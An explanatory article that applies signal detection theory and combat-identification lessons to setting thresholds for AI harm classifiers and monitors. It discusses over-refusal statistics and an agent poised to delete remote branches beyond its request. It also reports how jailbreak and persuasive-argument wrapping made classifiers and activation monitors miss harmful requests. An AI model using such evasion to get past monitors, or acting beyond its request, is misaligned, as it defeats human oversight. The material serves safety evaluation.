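# Setting Decision Thresholds for AI Harm Classifiers: Lessons from Combat Identification

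## The same decision in air defence and in AI safety

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a request, or an AI system's answer or action, is to be harmful. Companies run these classifiers alongside their large language models to stop harmful material that the main model would otherwise let pass. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system blocks or flags the material. The system will refuse legitimate requests (false refusals) if the threshold is too low and let harmful material through (missed harms) if it is too high.

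Soldiers and air-defence crews face a decision of the same form when something appears in a rifle sight or on a radar screen and they must shoot or hold fire on incomplete evidence. Combat identification means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friend, enemy or neutral before acting. Armed forces have studied its failures for decades and still suffer them. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft targeted the jet by mistake, according to a preliminary military assessment reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The United States had already lost three F-15s to friendly fire in the early weeks of the war with Iran. One pilot who ejected in a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident flew again, and about a month later a surface-to-air missile hit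 his jet over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

### Where harm classifiers sit

A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer, or the actions of an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic checked both requests and answers to keep chatbots from helping people build chemical, biological and similar weapons. One classifier scored the request. Another scored the answer as the model wrote it, estimating at each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. The system cut the answer off as soon as that estimate passed the threshold. A set of written rules, the "constitution", defined what counted as harmful. For example, the rules allowed explaining school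 chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

An answer may look harmful only when it is read together with the request that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the request classifier with one that scores the answer and the request together.

Agents raise a different worry, because they can cause harm while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepared to delete branches on a remote server when the user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier is meant to block such actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default on most of its paid individual and team plans.

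Some harm classifiers only flag behaviour, and leave a person or another model to review it and decide what to do. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier of this kind, which needs little compute, in front of one that needs more. In one version of their system, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second and refused no requests by itself.

In all these positions a graded score has to become a yes or a no, and the mathematics does not make the halfway mark the right threshold. Cunningham and colleagues started with the rate of refusals they would accept, and set thresholds so that 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, scored above them. If nearly all of those conversations are innocent, this fixes how many innocent people the system may turn away, and the share of harm it catches follows from that choice. For the first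 classifier, which takes little compute, they instead set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted the extra flagged traffic.

The wording of a prompt can also set the threshold. Anthropic's agent classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to "err on the side of blocking". Alone, this filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, instructed to reason carefully, re-examines whatever the filter flagged. Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

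### Combat identification and its failures

*Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), a study for Canada's defence research agency, describes four stages taken from earlier work by Dean and colleagues. Detection means noticing that something of possible interest is there. Classification assigns it to a general type, such as an armoured vehicle. Identification determines whether it is friend, enemy or neutral. Action means choosing what to do about it under the rules of engagement, the standing orders that govern when a soldier may fire.

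An AI system has a rough counterpart to each stage. Detection corresponds to which traffic reaches the classifier. Anthropic's agent, for example, can read files, or edit them inside the user's own project, without any check. Classification is working out what a command would do, identification is deciding whether that is harmful, and action is blocking, flagging or allowing it. The match is weakest at identification, because a request is harmful only under a definition that somebody wrote, while an aircraft belongs to one side or another regardless of anyone's rules.

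Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, models a soldier's judgment as something close to a score. The soldier starts with some baseline readiness to judge a target hostile. Each cue raises or lowers that level, and when it passes an "activation threshold" the soldier treats the target as an enemy. Fear, fatigue, training and past experience all shift the threshold. Laboratory experiments generally supported the model, but a planned field test was cancelled because the researchers could not find a military exercise that allowed enough control. Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier closely resembles this model because it also accumulates evidence piece by piece and the first threshold crossing decides the outcome, although fatigue does not shift its threshold.

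Combat identification fails in three ways. A soldier may fire on a friend, which the military calls fratricide and most people call friendly fire. A soldier may fire on a neutral, which Dean and colleagues called "neutricide". Or a soldier may fail to recognise an enemy, who is then free to attack. According to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted by another U.S. aircraft* (2026), the Pentagon announced on 6 December 2026 that its official term for friendly fire would now be "incorrect targeting", but the research uses the older words.

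Friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the U.S. Congress. Military writers had long assumed a figure of about 2%, but the share of casualties was far higher wherever good records survived from earlier wars. Even so, reducing friendly fire as far as possible could increase total losses. The study sketched a curve in which stricter precautions steadily reduce losses to friendly fire but increase losses to the enemy, so that past some point total losses rise again. The curve is not based on data, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

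Software users may similarly switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent were starting in a mode that skips permission checks, though these checks were requests for manual approval, not classifier blocks.

Misidentification also causes only some fratricide. According to U.S. Army figures on 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, misidentified targets caused 26% and poor coordination caused 45%. A better-placed threshold would have done little to prevent incidents in which units were in the wrong place.

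With those limits in mind, the two vocabularies line up as follows.

| Combat identification | Harm classification |
|---|---|
| Enemy | Harmful request, answer or action |
| Friend or neutral | Legitimate request, answer or action |
| Engage | Block or flag |
| Hold fire | Allow |
| Fratricide | False refusal |
| Enemy left unengaged | Missed harm |

The pairing is an inference from two separate literatures, not a finding of either. It also groups neutrals with friends, because a shooter should not have fired on either.

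### Counting the outcomes

Bryant and Smith had volunteers shoot at figures in a modified computer game and scored their choices in the standard terms of detection research. Shooting an enemy was a hit, and not shooting one was a miss. Shooting a friend was a false alarm, and not shooting one was a correct rejection.

A harm classifier has the same four possible outcomes. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 10 are harmful. The classifier blocks 9 of the harmful requests and 99 of the 990 harmless ones.

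| | Harmful (enemy) | Harmless (friend) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked (engaged) | Hit: 9 | False alarm: 99 |
| Allowed (not engaged) | Miss: 1 | Correct rejection: 891 |

Four quantities describe this result:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful: 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
- The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier blocks: 9 in 10, or 90%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks: 99 in 990, or 10%.
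- Precision is the share of blocks that are correct: 9 in 108, or about 8%.

If 1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests will produce eleven false alarms in every twelve blocks. This happens because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. In Bryant and Smith's game, half of the figures were enemies, so the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 90%.

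If we raise the threshold until the classifier blocks only 7 of the harmful requests and 7 of the harmless ones, precision rises to 50% and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.7%, but the misses increase from one to three. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Published figures seldom fill in all four cells. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, whereas Sharma and colleagues had reported a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points. This is a large improvement for users, but a flag rate includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it doesn't give the exact false-alarm rate or precision. Anthropic's first figures for its agent classifier include both kinds of error, but they come from separate sets of 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 dangerous ones, so nobody can calculate the precision from them without a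 base rate. Because there were only 52 dangerous actions, an ordinary confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

In a later experiment, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among the routine approval requests in a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Both figures are hit rates, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A hit rate alone therefore cannot separate a better ability to detect danger (sensitivity) from a greater readiness to block (criterion). The 0.4% false-alarm rate from the earlier test suggests that the classifier was not simply blocking everything, although Anthropic measured that rate on different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

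### Where the two settings part

In combat, either mistake can kill, whereas a chatbot's false refusal usually leaves somebody without an answer and a missed harm involving weapons could kill many people. A missile crew may make a handful of these decisions in a whole war, while a classifier makes one on every exchange, so even a flag rate of 0.05% produces 500 flags per million exchanges. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the first shot from a modern weapon is often fatal, which makes the mistake irreversible, whereas Anthropic says that a false positive from its agent classifier "costs a single retry".

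Opponents can also retry, and far more often than any air force could. When Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack an older version of their system, the participants sent it 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses. Designers can limit retries in some settings. For example, Anthropic's agent loses its autonomy after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

An AI company therefore cannot use a threshold from a missile battery or a shooting experiment to decide what score should stop an answer. Thresholds do not even carry over from one military job to another. In cases described by the Office of Technology Assessment, Navy fighters guarding an aircraft carrier treated an unknown aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise, while fighters covering a wide area gave it the benefit of the doubt. Both rules came from comparing the consequences of the same two mistakes. It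 is not yet settled whether that method, with the measurements armed forces have developed around it, also works for harm classifiers.

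## Separating how well a detector sees from how readily it acts

Signal detection theory is the branch of statistics that separates a detector's sensitivity from its readiness to act. It grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011), a chapter on intelligence analysis, traces the theory's founding paper of 1954 to research funded by the U.S. Army Signal Corps. Doctors, psychologists and machine-learning engineers have since adopted the theory.

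### Two overlapping groups of scores

Suppose a classifier scores every request, and we draw one bell curve for the scores of harmless requests and another for harmful ones. The harmful curve sits further to the right because harmful requests score higher on average. The curves still overlap, since a chemistry student's clumsy question can score higher than a carefully disguised attack.

The decision threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and the classifier blocks everything to the right of it. The share of the harmful curve to the right of the line is the hit rate, and the share of the harmless curve there is the false-alarm rate. Moving the line left raises both rates and moving it right lowers both, so no position eliminates both kinds of error while the curves overlap. Eliminating both requires moving the curves apart, for instance with better training data or a better gun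 sight. Similar uniforms on both sides move the curves closer together, and a later section describes an experiment on this effect.

McClelland describes a possible case of a shifting threshold. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but had not judged it hostile. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland suspects that the loss on the Stark had made commanders in the Gulf readier to fire. This is plausible, but we can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from two incidents, and a crew with poorer information about nearby aircraft could have made the same mistake without changing its threshold.

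### Measuring sensitivity and criterion

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the threshold. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

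The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets calculate z with NORM.S.INV.

The formulas follow from placing the centre of the harmless curve at 0, the centre of the harmful curve at d′ and the threshold at t. The harmless centre is t below the threshold, so z(false-alarm rate) is −t. The harmful centre is d′ − t above it, so z(hit rate) is d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second gives d′, whatever the threshold. Adding them, halving the sum and changing its sign gives c = t − d′/2, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A negative c therefore means the system blocks readily, and a positive c means it requires strong evidence before blocking.

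Now suppose a company runs a classifier that catches 69.1% of harmful requests and blocks 6.7% of harmless ones. Two suppliers offer replacements.

| Classifier | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1% | 6.7% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Stricter | 93.3% | 30.9% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better | 93.3% | 6.7% | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

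Both replacements catch 93.3% of harmful requests, and a company that tested them only on harmful requests would find nothing to choose between them. But the stricter classifier has the same d′ as the original. The company could have had its results for nothing by lowering its own threshold by one standard deviation. Only the better classifier recognises more harm at the same price in false refusals. (Its c differs from the original's although it blocks the same share of harmless requests, because the midpoint moved when the harmful curve did.)

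Accuracy also fails to separate how well a classifier detects harm from how readily it blocks requests. On a test where half the requests are harmful, the original and the stricter classifier are both right 81.2% of the time, although they make very different mistakes. If only 1% of requests are harmful, the original is right 93.1% of the time and the better classifier 93.3%, even though the original misses 31% of the harmful requests and the better one 7%. A classifier that never blocked anything would be more accurate than all three, at 99%. The overall refusal rate also barely distinguishes the original from the better classifier. In the same traffic, the original refuses 7.3% of all requests and the better one 7.5%.

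### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name comes from radar, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. A system that guesses at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so it lies on the diagonal. A higher d′ bends the curve closer to the corner where every harmful request is blocked and every harmless one is allowed. The original and stricter classifiers are points on the same curve, and the better classifier is on a higher one.

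For bell curves of equal spread, z(hit rate) = d′ + z(false-alarm rate), so d′ determines the whole ROC curve. A few points on three such curves show how sensitive a detector must be when few false alarms are allowed.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d′ = 2 | Hit rate if d′ = 3 | Hit rate if d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 46% | 82% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 76% | 96% | 99.7% |

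The top row is realistic for a chatbot with millions of users, and it matches the limit Cunningham and colleagues chose. At that setting, a classifier with a d′ of 2 would catch one harmful request in seven, and catching 90% would require a d′ of about 4.4. The right point on a system's curve depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the base rate, which the next two sections cover.

Engineers often summarize a whole curve by the area under it, abbreviated AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read an AI agent's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. On one test set, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.957.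 It caught 64% of the cases it was meant to catch when its threshold was set to keep false alarms within 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%. The study had required at least 80% at both settings.

### When the two groups differ in spread

The formulas for d′ and c assume that harmful and harmless scores are equally spread out. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the threshold moves, although it should stay the same. For the invented classifier in the previous section, d′ is 2.56 at the first threshold (90% hits, 10% false alarms) and 2.98 at the higher one (70% hits, 0.7% false alarms).

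This would happen if the harmful scores were more widely spread than the harmless ones. If we plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for several thresholds, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the harmless spread divided by the harmful spread. In the example the slope is 0.65, so the harmful scores are spread about one and a half times as widely as the harmless ones. Real harmful requests could easily produce such a wide spread of scores, since they range from blatant to heavily disguised.

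A version of d′ that allows for this uses the slope, s:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

It gives 2.51 at both of the example's thresholds, as it should. But calculating s requires hit and false-alarm rates from at least two thresholds, and most published tests of refusal report them for only one.

Unequal spread also means that catching the last few harmful requests requires blocking many more harmless ones. To catch 99% of harmful requests, the example classifier would have to block 63% of harmless ones, compared with 41% if the spreads were equal and d′ were 2.56. The ROC curves of two classifiers with different slopes can also cross, so that one classifier is better when false alarms must be rare and the other is better when misses must be rare.

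Language models show unequal spread on at least one task. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions in 168,000 trials, using the probability each model gave its answer as a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84. The paper's formula for d_a puts s beside the hit rate, which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio. Slopes for harm classifiers may differ and need to be measured separately, but these results are a reason to distrust a d′ based on one threshold.

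### Models predicting their own refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, April 2026) applied d′ and c to four models, all of which now have successors. Each model read a request and predicted whether it would refuse. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no memory of its prediction, and answered or refused. The 300 basic requests covered ten topics, such as weapons and fraud, and ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful. Each also came in two rewordings. A hit was a predicted refusal followed by a refusal, and a false alarm was a predicted refusal followed by compliance.

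| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama distinguished the requests it would refuse from those it would answer much better than GPT-5.2 did, but its predictions were less accurate because it predicted refusal far too readily. It was right in 98.9% of its predictions on requests it nearly always refused, but in only 68.7% on requests it nearly always answered. With the threshold at the midpoint, its d′ of 3.29 would give 95% correct predictions on both kinds of request. GPT-5.2 was already close to the roughly 88% that its lower d′ allows. The accuracy figures alone don't show that Llama needed a different threshold and GPT-5.2 needed better discrimination.

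The signal in this experiment was the model's own refusal. A model that refused every question about chemistry, and correctly predicted that it would, would have scored perfectly, so these values of d′ do not measure how well the models recognise harm.

The measured d′ depends on the cases in the test. For GPT-5.2, it was 1.78 among requests that the model nearly always answered and 0.51 among those it answered most of the time. Both are below the overall 2.40 because the full set includes the easy contrast between plainly safe and plainly harmful requests. A classifier tested mostly on easy cases will therefore seem more sensitive than it is on hard ones.

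### Two kinds of error across 21 models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) did not find that language models with more false refusals missed fewer harms. That pattern would hold if the models all recognised harm equally well and differed only in caution, because they would then lie on one ROC curve.

The study ran 21 open-weight models on four prompt sets and gathered more than seven million replies. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also acted as judges and sorted each reply into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate was the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and the harmful-compliance rate was the share of harmful prompts that it answered unsafely. Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, which is practically zero.

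These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a collection that includes many harmless prompts that sound risky.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen made fewer mistakes of both kinds than Airavata. Moving along a single curve can't reduce both, so the two models must lie on different curves, whatever the curves' shape. The difference between Llama and DeepSeek is harder to interpret. Llama refused more requests and complied with fewer harmful ones, which could reflect a difference in caution, ability or both.

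The correlation compares different models, whereas the trade-off occurs within a single model when someone makes it more or less cautious. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore go too far when they conclude that the two failures are "effectively orthogonal" and do not trade off in any predictable way. The correlation can hold across models while the failures still trade off within each one. An operator who makes Llama-3-8B more willing to answer should still expect somewhat more harm to get through.

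The correlation of −0.032 is also imprecise. With only 21 models, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The judges agreed almost perfectly about which models over-refuse (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly about harmful compliance (0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Random measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, so it could be masking a moderate trade-off across models. The gap between Qwen and Airavata is too large to be explained by such error.

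The audit's figures do not fit the formula for d′ either. It sensibly counted a safe answer to a harmful prompt as a success, so the share of harmful prompts refused is not 100% minus harmful compliance. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless prompts are tested. Airavata refused 40.7% of them on OR-Bench and 1.6% on XSTest, another collection built to detect needless refusals.

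### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

The surest way to compare two detectors is to set them to the same false alarm rate and count what each one catches. This comparison uses a single row of the ROC table above and doesn't assume that the detectors' scores follow bell curves. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) used it to test whether a monitor reading a model's activations could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The idea was that a model's activations might indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it.

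They built 38 versions of such a monitor on 15 open models. The monitors separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in ordinary tests, so the researchers tested them on 2,248 requests whose wording was misleading. Some were harmful requests written in slang, wrapped in a respectable-sounding argument, or disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Others were harmless requests in alarming words, such as one asking for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay.

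The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 1.1, meaning that the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests poorly and also leaned towards answering. A model has only one such pair of refusal rates, whereas a monitor's flagging rates change with its threshold. Mishra and colleagues therefore moved each monitor's threshold until it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, and then counted the harmful ones it flagged.

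| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, reading at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier that sees only which words the request contains | 24% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard is an activation monitor published earlier by other researchers, and its performance depended on where it read the activations. When it read them at the end of the request, it did worse than the model's refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. When it read them just before the reply, it did better in 12 and worse in none.

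At the later position, despite its apparent success, the monitor was mostly reading the model's decision about whether to refuse. When two models disagreed about a request, each monitor's score tended to match its own model's choice. Such a score can beat a yes-or-no refusal because it also picks up near-refusals. But it is of little use as an independent check, since it also falls if an argument persuades the model not to refuse.

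Part of its lead also came from counting refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. An audit of 135 replies that lacked these phrases, all to harmful requests, found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals worded differently. The models' true hit rate was therefore higher than 32%, which makes the earlier reading position's poor result look even worse.

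The study also shows how high detection rates can mislead without matching. With its threshold set on ordinary harmless requests, one monitor flagged 72% of the harmful requests that a model had answered and 79% of the successful jailbreaks. At the same threshold, it also flagged 35% of the harmless requests in the reworded set, while the models themselves had refused 4.5% of that set's harmless requests.

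Matching has a weakness, because the result depends on which harmless cases are chosen. When the threshold was set using only harmless requests with alarming words, this monitor beat the models' refusals by 47 percentage points. It had learned not to flag requests for alarming words alone, but at the same threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, while the models had refused 4% of them. The main comparison is also somewhat fragile, because each threshold is based on only about 24 flagged harmless requests per model.

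A separate classifier doesn't read the model's own decision, but it may still catch the same requests the model refuses. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared four safety classifiers on harmful requests that a model had refused and harmful requests it had answered. Taken together, the classifiers flagged the refused requests more often in all eight categories of harm, by factors from 1.13 to 1.88. A company that adds such a classifier to a model that already refuses harmful requests will gain less than the classifier's overall hit rate suggests, because the classifier only helps with requests the model would have answered.

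### Systems without a single score

A language model that refuses in its own words has no visible score, but its threshold can still be measured because the formulas for d′ and c need only the hit rate and false-alarm rate. Soldiers have no visible score either, and psychologists have calculated d′ and c for people for decades. A refusing model does lack a setting for adjusting the threshold directly, and how serious this is depends on the kind of system.

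Operators of a separate classifier can change its threshold at any time without retraining. One test run gives the whole ROC curve, because they can apply every possible threshold to the same scores. Changing the threshold doesn't raise d′, however, so it helps to know whether a classifier's errors come from its threshold or from how it ranks requests. Mishra and colleagues took harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 had flagged in plain wording and wrapped them in persuasive arguments. Its built-in verdict then flagged only 11% of them, but its underlying scores still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a lower threshold would recover many of the misses. Latent Guard, read at the end of the request, ranked requests poorly. When harmful and harmless requests had the same jailbreak wrapping, it did little better than chance at telling them apart in most of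 the models, and moving its threshold would only have traded missed harmful requests for false alarms, or the reverse.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether something is harmful. If it answers only yes or no, its operators can move the threshold by rewording the instructions, but they can't know in advance how far it will move, and they must rerun the whole test for each wording. If they can access the probability the judge assigns to "yes", they can use it as a score and treat the judge like any other classifier.

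Changing a judge's procedure can also alter sensitivity and criterion together. The rates Anthropic published for its agent classifier (see the previous section) give a d′ of 2.9 and a c of about −0.1 for the fast filter alone, and 3.6 and 0.8 with the slower second stage added. The second stage seems to have made the system both better at telling dangerous actions from ordinary ones and less ready to block. But if the scores for dangerous and ordinary actions are unequally spread, a change of threshold alone could produce the same pattern. The improvement is also uncertain because the test included few dangerous actions.

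The hardest system to adjust is one in which training has built a refusal habit into the model. Its developers can retrain it on a different balance of refusals and answers, but this is slow and expensive. Operators can instead change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with 72 system prompts while keeping the requests the same. The average c was 0.55 under prompts that put answering first and 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first, and every model had a lower c under the latter. At a d′ of 2.4, roughly the average in the study, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

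More detailed instructions changed how readily the models acted, but had little effect on how well they discriminated. When the prompts went from vague advice to explicit rules with a fallback for doubtful cases, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). d′ varied far more between models, from about 1 to about 4. The top of that range is uncertain because three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered at most 30 requests each, while the other ten answered 850. Still, an operator unhappy with both kinds of error will probably gain more from a different model than from a better prompt.

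Cacioli found a less tidy pattern on factual questions, where an instruction to be cautious hardly changed the criterion, c, and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, changed both c and the measured sensitivity, because the model also began to give different answers. Anyone who changes a prompt or a setting should therefore measure both error rates again.

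Developers can also train a model to have an adjustable refusal threshold. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model to begin each reply with a special marker that means either "refuse" or "respond". The probability of the refusal marker serves as a score, and moving a threshold on that score changed both correct and false refusals without retraining. In an ordinary model, the probability that the reply will open with a word such as "Sorry" can serve as a rough substitute. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, this substitute score caught 31% of harmful requests at the matched false-alarm rate, almost the same as the refusals themselves. It therefore gives operators a movable threshold but does not improve sensitivity.

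Even with a dial, some replies are still hard to score because they are neither refusals nor answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted every reply other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model that responded to a harmful request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative scored a miss, just as if it had given the harmful help.

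## Deriving a threshold from the cost of each error

A formula gives the best threshold from the cost of each type of error and the base rate. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces the formula to the founding paper of signal detection theory and notes that commercial weather forecasters adopted it in the 1970s.

### From two costs to a threshold

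Suppose a request arrives and the evidence gives a probability P that it is harmful. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, which has probability 1 − P, and that mistake costs C_FR, the cost of a false refusal. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, and that mistake costs C_MH, the cost of a missed harm. Blocking is cheaper on average when

(1 − P) × C_FR < P × C_MH

If we add P × C_FR to both sides and divide by the sum of the two costs, the rule is to block when

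P > C_FR / (C_FR + C_MH)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability of harm. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 1%. It can therefore be right to act on the less likely possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

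The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so they need not be measured in money. Each must be the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right decision in the same case. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates this with estimates for a lead-poisoning test. A missed case cost $6,159 and a correctly diagnosed case cost $4,361, so the miss itself cost only $1,798. Likewise, C_MH is the damage that blocking would have prevented. If a refused user can get the same instructions from another model within minutes, C_MH is small even when the resulting harm is severe.

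P depends on both how common harm is and what this particular request looks like. To separate them, we can use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is from a harmful request than from a harmless one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm before seeing the request by this ratio:

P/(1 − P) = [p/(1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

Here p is the base rate. The blocking rule is the same as requiring P/(1 − P) to exceed C_FR/C_MH, so the system should block when the likelihood ratio exceeds

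β* = [(1 − p)/p] × (C_FR/C_MH)

β* rises when harm is rarer and falls when harm is more severe. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, the best criterion is c = ln(β*)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. When β* is 1, c is 0 and the threshold sits at the midpoint between the two curves.

The base rate alone can move the threshold a long way. Kaivanto and Steel took a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1 and assumed that a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. For the United States, where they estimated that 50 people in 100,000 have the disease, β* is 5, and the best threshold catches fewer than one case in seven. For Lusaka province in Zambia, where the figure is 870 in 100,000, β* is 0.28, and the best threshold catches 96% of cases but also flags 78% of healthy people.

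### A worked example

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Then β* is 9,999 × 1/10,000, or almost exactly 1, because the rarity of harmful requests offsets their severity. This puts the threshold almost exactly midway between the centres of the harmless and harmful distributions. At a d′ of 3, the midpoint is 1.5 standard deviations from each centre, which gives a hit rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%.

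A million requests would include 100 harmful ones. The classifier would catch 93 of them and refuse about 66,800 legitimate requests, or roughly 700 for every harmful request caught. This ratio is acceptable because we assumed that catching one harmful request is worth 10,000 false refusals. Blocking nothing would be as bad as a million false refusals. The classifier reduces this to about 134,000, with roughly half from false refusals and half from the seven missed harmful requests.

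A company might still be unwilling to refuse one legitimate request in fifteen. It might instead cap false refusals at 0.38%, the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their classifiers. The table compares this cap with the cost-based threshold, for the same classifier and a better one.

| Classifier and threshold | Hit rate | False refusals per million requests | Missed harms per million | Total cost, in false refusals |
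|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3, cost-based | 93% | 66,800 | 7 | 134,000 |
| d′ = 3, capped at 0.38% | 63% | 3,800 | 37 | 374,000 |
| d′ = 4, cost-based | 98% | 22,700 | 2 | 45,000 |
| d′ = 4, capped at 0.38% | 91% | 3,800 | 9 | 95,000 |

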